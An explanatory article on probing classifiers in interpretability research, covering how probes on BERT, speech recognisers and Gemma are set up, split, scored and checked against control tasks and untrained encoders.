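# Probing neural networks with auxiliary classifiers, and how a biased probe misleads

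## What a probe is and which claims it can support

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers that a larger, already trained neural network computes on the way to its output. The probe uses these numbers to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun or whose voice is on a recording. People can't interpret the numbers by looking at them, but training a probe takes little compute and helps researchers find out which properties can be predicted from them.

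A speech recogniser should produce the same text whoever is talking, yet a classifier can often identify the speaker from the numbers in the network's fifth layer. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied wav2vec2, a network first trained on 960 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts, which engineers can then tune into a recogniser. Given the fifth-layer numbers for a single frame of sound, about 25 milliseconds long, their classifier picked the right speaker 53.8% of the time in the untuned version. Always guessing the most common speaker would be right about 0.4% of the time. In the version tuned for recognition, the classifier did worse in the later layers but still beat that guess at every layer.

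The recogniser may use information about the voice to work out the words, or that information may merely remain in the layer without affecting anything later in the network. Some of the score may also come from the classifier's own training, since it had plenty of labelled examples to learn from.

### The parts of a probing experiment

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The list that a hidden layer produces for an input, or for one word or frame of it, is called a representation. In the base version of wav2vec2, a representation has 768 numbers. The numbers in a representation depend on the network's weights, the values that training adjusts. Probing changes only the probe's own weights and keeps the network's weights fixed, so researchers call the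 network frozen.

The property can be anything for which labels exist. Besides speaker identity, two text tasks come up often. Part-of-speech tagging marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Named-entity recognition picks out the names of people, places and organisations.

Researchers fit the probe on training data and score it on held-out test data, because a classifier can memorize its training examples. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, then picks the answer with the highest sum. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe has one or more hidden layers and can use combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses. The score of either probe means little without a baseline to compare it with. One baseline is chance, the accuracy of random guessing. Another is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving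 the most common label. The majority baseline can be high. Most words in a newspaper are not names, so a classifier that labels every word "not a name" is right about most of them.

Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, a short critical survey of the method, writes the set-up down formally. The original network is a function f that maps an input x to an output ŷ. Its representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe is a second function, g, which maps f_l(x) to ẑ, a guess at the property z. There are two datasets: D_O, on which the original network trained, and D_P, which pairs inputs with values of z and which serves to train and test the probe. The probe's score is then

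PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

In the opening case, f is wav2vec2, l is 5, z is the speaker, g is a linear probe, D_P comes from 100 hours of labelled audiobook speech, and PERF is accuracy on the held-out fifth of the data. People usually quote a probing score to make a claim about f, but the score has four arguments, and changing g or D_P can change it even if f stays the same.

### From thermometer to craftsperson

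The method began with word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that stand for words. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, objected that researchers judged embeddings on a few tasks, mainly word similarity, and almost only in English. He trained classifiers to predict linguistic properties from embeddings in a range of languages. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, applied the idea to the hidden layers of a translation network to find out how much grammar it had learned from plain text. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) probed sentence embeddings, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, probed networks that classify images. Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, predicted speech sounds from the layers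 of a speech recogniser.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The comparison is right in that training a probe doesn't change the network being measured. But a probe, unlike a thermometer, can get better at its task when given more examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) objected to the comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Stanford NLP's blog post about their work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares probes to craftspeople instead, because what a craftsperson makes depends on skill as well as material. The post points out that one can train a powerful network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise them.

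Probe bias can be defined as any increase or decrease in a probe's score that comes from the probe's power, training or data rather than from the layer being probed.

Memorised words pull the score up. Suppose a probe has to predict parts of speech, and the layer makes it easy to tell which word is which. The probe can then store the usual tag of each word in its training data and score well, even if the layer draws no distinction at all between nouns and verbs. Word identity goes a long way here. Shen and colleagues got 62.8% of parts of speech right from embeddings that give a word the same numbers in every sentence. (Hewitt and Liang's measure of this effect, selectivity, subtracts the probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels from its accuracy on the real ones.)

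Poor training lowers a probe's score. In *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) trained speaker classifiers on several layers of a frozen recogniser for ten passes through the data each. If a classifier on a deep layer needed thirty passes to converge, its score after ten would be too low, and a graph of accuracy against depth would show a decline partly because training stopped too early. Their accuracy figures alone cannot rule this out.

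### Five claims about one score

Belinkov found that studies treat a good probing score as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. Some also take it as evidence of how the network does its job. For the recogniser, it helps to separate five claims: that the speaker is decodable from the fifth layer, that the layer makes the speaker easy to extract, that training put this information there, that the network uses it, and that some other layer has erased it. The usual experiment, with one probe and one majority baseline, supports only the first.

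**Decodable** means that a stated probe, trained on stated data, predicts the property better than a stated baseline. This claim is narrower than the usual hypothesis behind a probing study, which, as Stanford NLP explains, is that the network has developed some notion of the property for its own purposes. Nobody can test that hypothesis directly, so researchers use held-out examples to test a claim about one family of probes, one training procedure, one dataset and one baseline. For example, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul et al., 2026) reports that a linear probe on layer 6 of Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that accepts audio, named the speaker 99.7% of the time, where chance is 0.2%. Every speaker in the test data also appeared in the training data, which is necessary for a probe that answers with a name. The result therefore covers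 known speakers, as the paper notes, and doesn't show how well the layer would separate new voices.

For some purposes, decodability is enough. If the concern is privacy, the question is whether somebody who obtains the layer's output can identify the speaker, and it hardly matters what the recogniser does with the voice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, accordingly lists audits for sensitive information among the appropriate uses of probes.

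**Easy to extract** is a claim about the form information takes. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as rows of hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture. When Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the top. A layer computes its numbers from the layer below, so it cannot contain anything about the image that the layer below lacked (the data processing inequality). The error fell because the higher layers put the information in a form that a linear probe could use more easily.

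To claim that information is easy to extract, a study has to vary the effort, through the strength of the probe or the number of training examples, and show that little is enough. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine effort and accuracy in one number, the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the representations. Researchers switch between claims about how much information a representation contains and claims about how easy it is to extract, without much noticing. *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019) reports better speaker verification from its model's lower layers and at first concludes, with appropriate caution, that these layers contain more speaker information or at least hold it "in a more accessible form". By the end of the section,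 it drops this qualification and states that "more speaker information resides in its lower layers".

The claim that **training put it there** requires a comparison with an untrained encoder, a network of the same design with random weights. Even random layers can help a probe considerably. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, an untrained network lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) finds that a linear probe recognises speakers less well in the later layers of wav2vec2 and data2vec, a similar speech network, than in untrained copies. The paper tentatively suggests that deeper layers, even random ones, blend in more of the surrounding recording and so average out everything except the voice. In the opening case, the 53.8% can be compared only with the majority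 baseline, and layer 0, the input to the stack, already gave 46.7%. Those figures don't justify crediting training with much of the score.

**Used** means that the network's own output depends on the property as the layer represents it. No probing score, however high, can establish this, because the probe and the rest of the network process the same representation separately. Probing usually leaves the question open, as it does for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. According to *Beyond Transcription* (2025), probes on Whisper's encoder classify the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25 and distinguish clean from noisy recordings with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27. Whisper might use both properties to transcribe better, by adjusting for a higher voice or for traffic in the background, or it might represent them without using them. To find out, researchers have to intervene by changing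 or removing the property in the representation, then run the rest of the network and see whether the transcript changes. Belinkov reports that some experiments of this kind on language models found that the network relied on the property the probe had detected, while others found little effect.

A probe can score highly on a property that explains little of the variation in a layer's representations. Shen and colleagues also predicted the representations from known properties. In the top layers of the tuned recogniser, a probe could still identify the speaker, but the speaker explained very little of the variation.

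**Erased** is the hardest of the five claims to support, because it says that something is absent, and a probe's accuracy can fall without any loss of information. Adi and colleagues assume that if a classifier cannot predict the speaker from a layer, then the layer does not encode the speaker, or not effectively. They saw accuracy fall with depth and concluded that the network develops representations that do not vary with the speaker. In the untuned wav2vec2, however, speaker accuracy drops from 73.3% at layer 3 to 49.3% at layer 6, then climbs to 95.3% at layer 12. Layer 12 can get the speaker's identity only from the layers beneath it, so the information the probe missed at layer 6 must still have been there, in a form that was harder for the probe to use or spread over other frames.

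Two-dimensional plots can also mislead, by making information look erased when a probe could still find it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper* (Stuhlmann and Saxer, 2025) plots representations from a large wav2vec2 model tuned for speech recognition. Ten speakers form distinct clusters at layer 5 but are mixed together at layer 24. The speaker information may still be there, because a two-dimensional plot of about a thousand dimensions can easily hide what a linear probe would find. In a smaller recogniser from the same family, Shen and colleagues' linear probe still beat the baseline at the top layer.

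A claim that a property has been erased therefore has to specify which methods it covers. The modest version is that a stated class of methods fails to recover the property, and a serious attempt with each method can support it. The strong version is that any method would fail, which no list of failed attempts can prove. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) tries to make a speech recogniser forget particular speakers and measures success with an attack on each layer. The attack drops to chance, and the paper concludes that "no residual identity information remains within the encoder". The measurement supports only the modest version, for that attack. *What does a network layer hear?* (Li, Yuan and Lee, 2019) uses a different kind of evidence. It reconstructs audible speech from each layer of a recogniser, and a speaker-verification system does barely better than chance on the speech from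 the last layer.

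## Setting up a probe for parts of speech, named entities and speakers

Most probing studies follow the same steps, whatever they set out to show. The researchers state a claim, choose labels, and decide which piece of text or sound gets a label. They then extract the representations, split the data, fit the probe and score it, and they repeat this for every layer and for several random seeds. Some of these steps look like bookkeeping, but a careless choice at almost any of them can move the score by more than the gap between neighbouring layers. The choices differ for the three properties:

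| | Part of speech | Named entity | Speaker identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "brand" is a noun | "Barack Obama" is a PERSON | this recording is of speaker 14 |
| Unit | one token | a span of one or more tokens | one frame, or a whole utterance |
| Input to the probe | the token's representation | the average over the span | the frame's representation, or the average over the utterance |
| Hold out for testing | word types | names | recording sessions |
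| Main trap in scoring | a few tags cover most words | most words are not names | some speakers may have far more recordings |

### Claim, labels and unit

Much of the probing literature concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One testable claim about BERT is "A linear probe on layer 6 of BERT tags words absent from its training data more accurately than the same probe on BERT's input embeddings." "BERT knows grammar" is too vague to test. The testable claim requires splitting the data so that the test words don't appear in the probe's training set. It also specifies the baseline, which is the input embeddings, because they ignore context.

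Some label sets require finer distinctions than others. The Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed newspaper text, has 45 tags by the usual count, so a probe has to tell singular nouns from plural ones and past tense from present. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trains probes on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, to distinguish only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Scores on these two label sets are not comparable, even for the same layer. Linguists also disagree about how to label the same phenomenon, and *A Matter of Framing* (2020) studies how the linguistic theory behind the labels affects probing results.

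The probe's input depends on the property being predicted. A part of speech belongs to one word, so the tagging probe takes the representation of a single token. A name can span several words, so the simplest probe for named entities averages their vectors and predicts one label from the result. For "Barack Obama", it should predict PERSON from (h_Barack + h_Obama) / 2. A speaker's voice is present throughout a recording, so the probe can predict the speaker from a single frame, as in the wav2vec2 experiment, or from the average of all frames in an utterance. Averaging usually makes the speaker easier to identify because it reduces the variation between individual sounds and keeps what stays constant.

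Networks split uncommon words into pieces. "Pineapples" may become "pinea" and "pples", and the experimenter has to choose which piece represents the word. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used the last piece, while *A Matter of Framing* uses the first. Either choice is defensible in BERT, because each token's representation can draw on the words to both sides. In a decoder-only model such as Llama, a representation depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so in "Barack Obama" the vector for "Barack" is computed without "Obama". *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes using the last token of a span as standard practice for these models.

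That practice affects the probe's scores in the lowest layers. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probes the names of places and historical figures in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and reports that 97% of the names take up more than one token. At layer 0, before any mixing between tokens, the vector for the last token is just the embedding of the name's final fragment. If the score rises over the next layers, part of the rise comes from the network joining the fragments.

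Audio has a similar problem, since a frame can straddle two speech sounds. Rahul and colleagues labeled each 40-millisecond frame with the sound that fills most of it. They trained a second probe only on frames where one sound fills at least 80%. The best scores were nearly identical (0.649 and 0.646). But the full set includes all the frames that meet the 80% threshold, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the probe does on the more mixed ones.

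### Edge probing

Probes for the two text tasks usually use edge probing, which *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced so that one probe design could serve eight tasks. Edge probing treats each annotation in a sentence as a labelled edge attached to one or two spans of tokens. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the span "brand" is labelled "noun" and the span "Disney" is labelled "organization". A task about the relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject, uses two spans.

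The probe handles an edge in four steps:

1. It shrinks each token's vector inside the span to 256 numbers with a learned linear map.
2. It combines these vectors into one. Rather than a plain average, Tenney and colleagues use a weighted one, r = Σ a_i e_i, where e_i is the shrunken vector of token i and the weights a_i add up to 1. The probe learns how to set the weights, so it can favour the surname over the first name if that helps. A plain average is the case in which all the weights are equal.
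3. It passes the result (or both results, if there are two spans) through a small MLP.
4. It outputs a separate probability between 0 and 1 for every label.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the span. If it can distinguish Disney the company from Disney the man, the surrounding words must have influenced the vector for "Disney" inside the network. Edge probing also supplies the name's position, so the probe only has to classify the type of name.

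Liu and colleagues used a simpler design. Their probes are linear and, for tagging and named entities, take the vector of one word at a time. For named entities, each word's label marks whether it begins a name, continues one or lies outside any name, along with the type of name. The probe therefore has to find names as well as classify them, using a single vector for each word.

On the 12-layer version of BERT, the edge probe scored 96.2 on entities, while Liu and colleagues' probe scored 82.7 at its best layer. On context-free embeddings, the same probes scored 90.9 and 53.5. The 13-point gap on BERT is not a fact about BERT itself, because the studies also used different corpora, probe types and versions of BERT (one of which ignores capital letters). The edge probe is told where the names are, which must account for much of the gap, since a span known to be a name is often easy to classify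 from the words alone.

### Extracting the representations

Since the network is frozen, researchers can run it once over all the data, store the representations, and train as many probes as they like on them. They have to say exactly which representations they stored, because each layer of a transformer such as BERT, Llama or Gemma contains several operations, and they could take the vector after any of them. The operations are attention, which mixes information between tokens; a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately; and some normalisation steps. "Layer 12" usually means the output of the whole layer.

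In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on eight points in every layer of image and language models. Choosing both the layer and the point within it improved accuracy substantially more than choosing the best layer and always using the block's output. For language models, one fixed choice, the second normalisation step at 60% of the network's depth, achieved on average 86% of the possible improvement over the last layer's output. Their tasks were image and text classification, so the best place for a tagging probe may well be different.

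Odonnat and colleagues averaged over tokens, leaving out padding and the special markers that a model adds at the beginning and end of its input. For audio, Rahul and colleagues also left any written instruction out of the input. In a decoder, a prompt such as "Listen to this audio" would change the representation of every audio frame after it, so the probe's score would depend partly on the prompt.

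Labels and representations also have to line up. Gemma-4-12B cuts its audio into frames of 640 samples at 16,000 samples a second, so a three-second recording should yield 48,000 / 640 = 75 vectors. Rahul and colleagues checked this count on their first recording and would have stopped the run if it had been wrong, because one extra vector at the start would shift every label after it. For text, Tenney and colleagues automatically matched the corpus's word boundaries to each model's pieces by aligning characters.

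### Splitting the data

A random split of sentences into training and test sets measures how well the probe does on more text of the same kind. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorises each word's usual tag will do well. In the edge-probing study, BERT's context-free embeddings alone scored 88.4 on parts of speech, compared with 96.7 for a mix of all BERT's layers.

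To keep a tagging probe from memorizing each word's tag, researchers can hold out word types. If "brand" is in the test set, it never appears in the training set, so the probe has to rely on something that "brand" shares with other nouns. This is awkward for words like "the", since English has few articles and removing one takes most examples of its tag out of training. A sensible compromise is to hold out only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and to report the ordinary score next to the stricter one.

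A named-entity probe should be tested on names that are absent from its training data. If "Barack Obama" appears in both the training and test sets, the probe could memorize that this name is a PERSON. The variants "Obama" and "President Obama" have to go in the same set as the full name, and a strict split would also put "Michelle Obama" there, because a probe whose input is an average over the span may rely on the surname.

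For speaker identity, every speaker must appear in training, so researchers can hold out recording sessions instead. The microphone, room and background noise stay the same within a session. If recordings from one session appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may score well by recognising the room rather than the voice. Splitting frames at random is worse, because a test frame's immediate neighbour, which sounds almost the same, may be in the training set. Rahul and colleagues kept utterances whole but reported no separation by session, so recording conditions may partly explain their 99.7% for speaker identity.

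A probe for gender should be tested on speakers who are not in its training data. Otherwise, it can learn the gender label for each speaker and score well even on a layer that doesn't encode a general difference between male and female voices. Rahul and colleagues used different speakers for training and testing for every property except speaker identity.

Whatever the split, it should be the same at every layer. Otherwise an easier test set could look like a better layer. Any scaling of the inputs should use the mean and variance of the training set alone, and a third part of the data, the validation set, should serve for decisions such as when to stop training. (None of this helps if the network itself saw the test items in its own training, which is a separate problem.)

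### Fitting the probe

A linear probe turns its weighted sums, or scores, into probabilities with the softmax function. For a representation h and K possible labels, the probability of label k is

p(z = k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

Here w_k is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b_k is a single number called the bias, and the sum runs over all K labels. If the scores for noun, verb and adjective are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct label, averaged over the training examples. The loss for this word is about 0.41 if it is a noun and about 2.41 if it is an adjective.

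The edge probe outputs a separate probability for each label, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. This suits tasks where several labels can be right at once, and it lets Tenney and colleagues analyse each label separately.

With 768 inputs and 45 tags, the linear probe has 768 × 45 weights and 45 biases, or 34,605 parameters. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 768 × 1,000 + 1,000 parameters in its hidden layer and 1,000 × 45 + 45 in its output layer, or 814,045 in total. The MLP probe has over 23 times as many parameters, which gives it far more capacity to learn the task on its own.

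A linear probe can still be large. Each Gemma-4-12B representation has 3,840 numbers, and the training part of TIMIT, a corpus of short English sentences read aloud, has 462 speakers. A linear speaker probe on Gemma therefore has 1,774,542 parameters, more than twice as many as the MLP tagger, and it learns them from fewer than 4,000 utterances.

Training should continue until the probe stops improving on the validation set. Tenney and colleagues checked the edge probe every 1,000 steps on most tasks and stopped after 20 checks without improvement. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes through the data and stopped after three without improvement. Rahul and colleagues gave every probe the same 1,000 updates, which is simpler but can leave a probe that learns slowly undertrained.

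### Choosing the metric

Suppose a text has 1,000 words and 100 of them belong to names. A probe that labels every word "not a name" has an accuracy of 90%. Another probe finds 80 of the 100 name words and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. It gets 890 words right, an accuracy of 89%, so it scores lower than the first probe, which has learned nothing about names.

Balanced accuracy corrects this by computing the accuracy within each class and then averaging. The constant answer is right on 0% of name words and 100% of the rest, which averages to 50%. The useful probe gets 80% and 90%, which averages to 85%. With 45 tags, balanced accuracy averages 45 accuracies, so a rare tag counts as much as the tag for common nouns. This makes the result noisier, because a tag with only a dozen test examples can shift the average noticeably.

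AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the probe's probabilities instead of its final answers. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen name word a higher probability of being a name than a randomly chosen other word, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a word a name, or on how common names are. For more than two classes, one can compute it for each class against all the others and average the results.

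Neither measure shows how many of the flagged words are really names. In the example, 90 of the 170 flags are wrong, despite a balanced accuracy of 85%. The F1 score accounts for these errors by combining the share of true names that the probe finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and here it is 0.59. Studies with many labels either pool all decisions into one F1 score (micro-averaging), so that common labels dominate, or average the F1 scores of the labels (macro-averaging), so that all count equally. Tenney and colleagues used micro-averaging, while Rahul and colleagues used macro-averaging. The choice matters in the latter's test for word onsets, where always answering "no onset" gives a macro-F1 of 0.47, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. For speaker identity, Rahul and colleagues used plain accuracy, which is fair because TIMIT has ten sentences from each speaker.

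It also helps to compare the probe with a ceiling. Belinkov notes that some studies use human performance, the best published system, or a model trained specifically for the task. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the best linear probe on the 12-layer BERT reached 96.95% on Penn Treebank tags, one point below the best earlier system without pretraining. On named entities it was almost nine points below.

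### Repeating by layer and seed

A layer profile plots the probe's score against the layer's position in the network. If someone picks the best of 49 layers by test score, some of its lead will be luck. Odonnat and colleagues call a maximum chosen this way an oracle and treat it as an upper bound. *World Properties without World Models* avoids the problem by choosing the layer on validation data or, for its stricter splits, by fixing it in advance at 60% of the network's depth.

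Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the score depends on the probe's starting weights and the order of the examples, and repeating it with different splits shows the effect of which examples went into the test set. Rahul and colleagues used five splits but only one seed. For each peak, they also report the range of layers that score at least 95% as high, which is often wide enough to make the exact peak unimportant.

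A profile can also change for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. *Every Part Has Its Role* trained Llama-3-8B further on specially prepared material about concepts, and the part-of-speech probes improved in the later layers. They improved by nearly the same amount in matched models trained further without this material, so the preparation accounts for little of the improvement.

### Layer profiles in BERT and in a speech recogniser

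Liu and colleagues' figures for the 12-layer BERT give a typical pair of profiles:

| Layer | Part-of-speech score | Named-entity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.99 | 53.50 |
| 3 | 96.08 | 73.83 |
| 6 | 96.95 | 80.81 |
| 9 | 96.68 | 82.71 |
| 12 | 96.09 | 80.64 |

Tagging scores peak at layer 6 and named-entity scores at layer 9. But every layer from 3 to 12 is within a point of the best tagging score, so "parts of speech are in layer 6" would be a poor description of these results. Named-entity scores rise more slowly with depth, and layers 8 to 11 score almost the same.

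The best-known claim about such profiles comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Older language software worked in stages: it tagged words, then parsed the sentence, and only then tackled meaning. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They trained a series of edge probes in which the first gets only layer 0, the next gets layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain from adding layer ℓ is Δ(ℓ), and the "expected layer" of a task is the average layer, weighted by these gains:

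expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If the score rises by 4 points at layer 1, 3 points at layer 2 and 1 point at layer 3, the expected layer is (4 + 6 + 3) / 8, or about 1.6. The probe's score at layer 0 doesn't count.

Part-of-speech information appeared earliest in BERT's layers, followed by phrase structure, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Named entities fitted this order less neatly. The abstract places them after parsing, but the probe could label many of them from layer 1, while accuracy on harder cases kept improving up to the top layer. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto", the probes first labeled Toronto as a city and only in later layers as a team.

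Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but disputed the interpretation. Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are, and on several of the tasks, examples that span more words tend to need higher layers. Grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than names of similar length, at every length, but the order reversed when short names were compared with long-distance relations. The researchers could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks by changing the mix of lengths in the test data.

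Part-of-speech tagging was not among the seven, so this objection does not affect its early place. But *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), which found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, reports that part-of-speech information is spread over more layers than the peak suggests. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original probes and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". The measured order holds for the original data, but the stronger claim that BERT runs through the stages of a classical pipeline now looks doubtful.

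In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass probed DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser with two convolutional layers followed by seven recurrent ones. An MLP probe with 500 hidden units classified each frame as one of 60 phones, which are individual speech sounds such as the "b" in "bought". Always guessing the most common phone would give 7.25% accuracy. The probe's accuracy rose after the first convolutional layer, dropped sharply after the second, climbed again to 33.7% at the fifth recurrent layer and then fell towards the top. Belinkov and Glass suggest that the top layers keep less local detail because they represent longer stretches of sound, which a recogniser needs to spell words.

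Their paper also contains an example of probe bias. Each convolutional layer halves the number of frames, so the probe had about 988,000 training examples at the input but only 234,000 after the second layer. The smaller training set might have lowered accuracy, so they ran the convolutions again without skipping frames. The large drop at the second layer remained, but the decline at the top became milder. The reduced number of frames, or the coarser timing that came with it, had therefore exaggerated the decline at the top.

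### Gemma-4-12B on TIMIT

The study by Rahul and colleagues follows nearly the whole procedure on a current model, Gemma-4-12B, which lacks the separate speech encoder that most language models use for audio. A single linear map turns each 40-millisecond frame into a vector, which the language model's 48 layers then process. Counting the linear map's output as layer 0, this gives 49 representations to probe. The study uses linear probes and 4,620 TIMIT utterances, or about 357,000 frames.

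For pitch and loudness, the probe predicts a number rather than a class, and the score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

| Property | Measure | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at layer 48 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | R² | 4 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Loudness | R² | 5 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Speaker identity | accuracy | 6 | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
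| Voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate) | macro-F1 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Phone identity | macro-F1 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

Simple acoustic properties peak first, speaker identity peaks soon after, and phone identity and the beginnings of words peak at layer 11. The exact order deserves little weight, because speaker identity stays near its peak from layer 3 to layer 8, and phone identity from layer 8 to layer 11. Rahul and colleagues describe a coarse progression with overlapping regions.

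A probe for word onsets could score well by detecting any change of sound, because words usually begin where one phone changes to another. To check for this, Rahul and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish word beginnings from changes of phone inside a word. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 against a baseline of 0.43. Detecting changes of sound cannot explain that score, though stress or the typical first sounds of English words might.

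Most of what the later layers lose is fine detail. By layer 24 the speaker probe is right 1.6% of the time and the phone probe's macro-F1 has fallen to 0.13, while the pitch probe still has an R² of 0.46. Gender remains detectable in much later layers than speaker identity. Its probe peaks at layer 8 with a macro-F1 of 0.998 and stays within 5% of that up to layer 33. Rahul and colleagues also report 0.998 for the last layer, but this seems inconsistent with scores staying near the peak only up to layer 33, so the late figure is uncertain.

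If the top layer does still encode gender, that could explain the little speaker information left there. Picking at random from the speakers of the right gender, out of 462 in all, would be correct about 0.4% of the time, which is also the probe's accuracy at layer 48. The match may be a coincidence, since the difference from chance is only a few utterances.

Rahul and colleagues describe these declines as a loss of linear accessibility and don't claim that the information is gone. Poor fitting may also have affected the results. They trained the probes for all 49 layers with the same optimiser settings and number of updates, and in the deeper layers some of the control probes for pitch and loudness, trained on shuffled labels, gave erratic scores. Poor fitting alone probably can't explain the drop in speaker accuracy from 99.7% to 1.6%, but a study comparing, say, layers 24 and 30 would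 need to train its probes to convergence first.

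## Checking whether the probe learned the task by itself

Training every probe to convergence prevents scores that are too low, but it makes scores that are too high more likely, because the probe also has more chance to memorise each word's tag. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* points out that, in the extreme case where a representation preserves the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe can learn any task that it could have learned from the sentence itself.

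Stanford NLP illustrates the problem with an invented language. Its words fall into three classes, Q, R and S, but the network's layer has only two symbols and uses the same one for R and S. A probe that receives only the symbol will confuse R with S, and these errors correctly show that the layer doesn't separate them. Real representations usually also carry traces of which word they stand for, so the probe can eliminate these errors by memorising which words are R and which are S.

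Researchers mostly use two checks. They run the same probe on an untrained encoder, or they keep the trained network and replace the real labels with random ones that the probe can learn only by memorising words.

### Comparing with an untrained encoder

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained LSTMs of similar size on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word. They also probed two untrained LSTMs, with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, took the network's state at one word and chose among the 45 Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags. They repeated the experiment with a tenth and a hundredth of the probe's training sentences.

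| Probe's training data | Untrained encoder, best layer | Best trained encoder | Each word's most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

The last column comes from a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, so it needs no network.

With all the data, an untrained encoder comes within about three points of the best trained one. Comparing a score of 97.0% only with random guessing would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of training the encoder. With 1% of the data, roughly 400 sentences, the gap grows to 20 points, and the untrained encoder falls below the lookup table.

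Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. Even with random weights, an LSTM mixes earlier words into its current state, so these combinations are available to the probe. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the state, choosing among about 1,000 words. Probes did better on the untrained encoders than on any trained one. The trained encoders' lead in tagging is therefore unlikely to come from a better record of the surrounding words. It is more likely that training gave them something useful for grammar.

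The amount of probe data can change which network looks better. One of the training tasks was autoencoding, in which the network learns to reproduce its own input. With all the probe data, the best autoencoder reached 93.1% on tags, slightly below the untrained encoder. With 1% of the data, the autoencoder reached 82.3% and the untrained encoder 74.5%.

Probe accuracy also varies by layer in an untrained encoder. On tagging, the untrained encoders scored about 94% at the first layer and 90% at the second. Most of the trained networks also did better at the first layer than the second, so this pattern may not show where training puts grammar. Anyone who interprets a peak in a trained network's accuracy by layer should plot the untrained encoder's accuracy next to it.

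A single random network may be unusually good or bad, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares BERT with 100 random copies. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) If B is the number of copies and b is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

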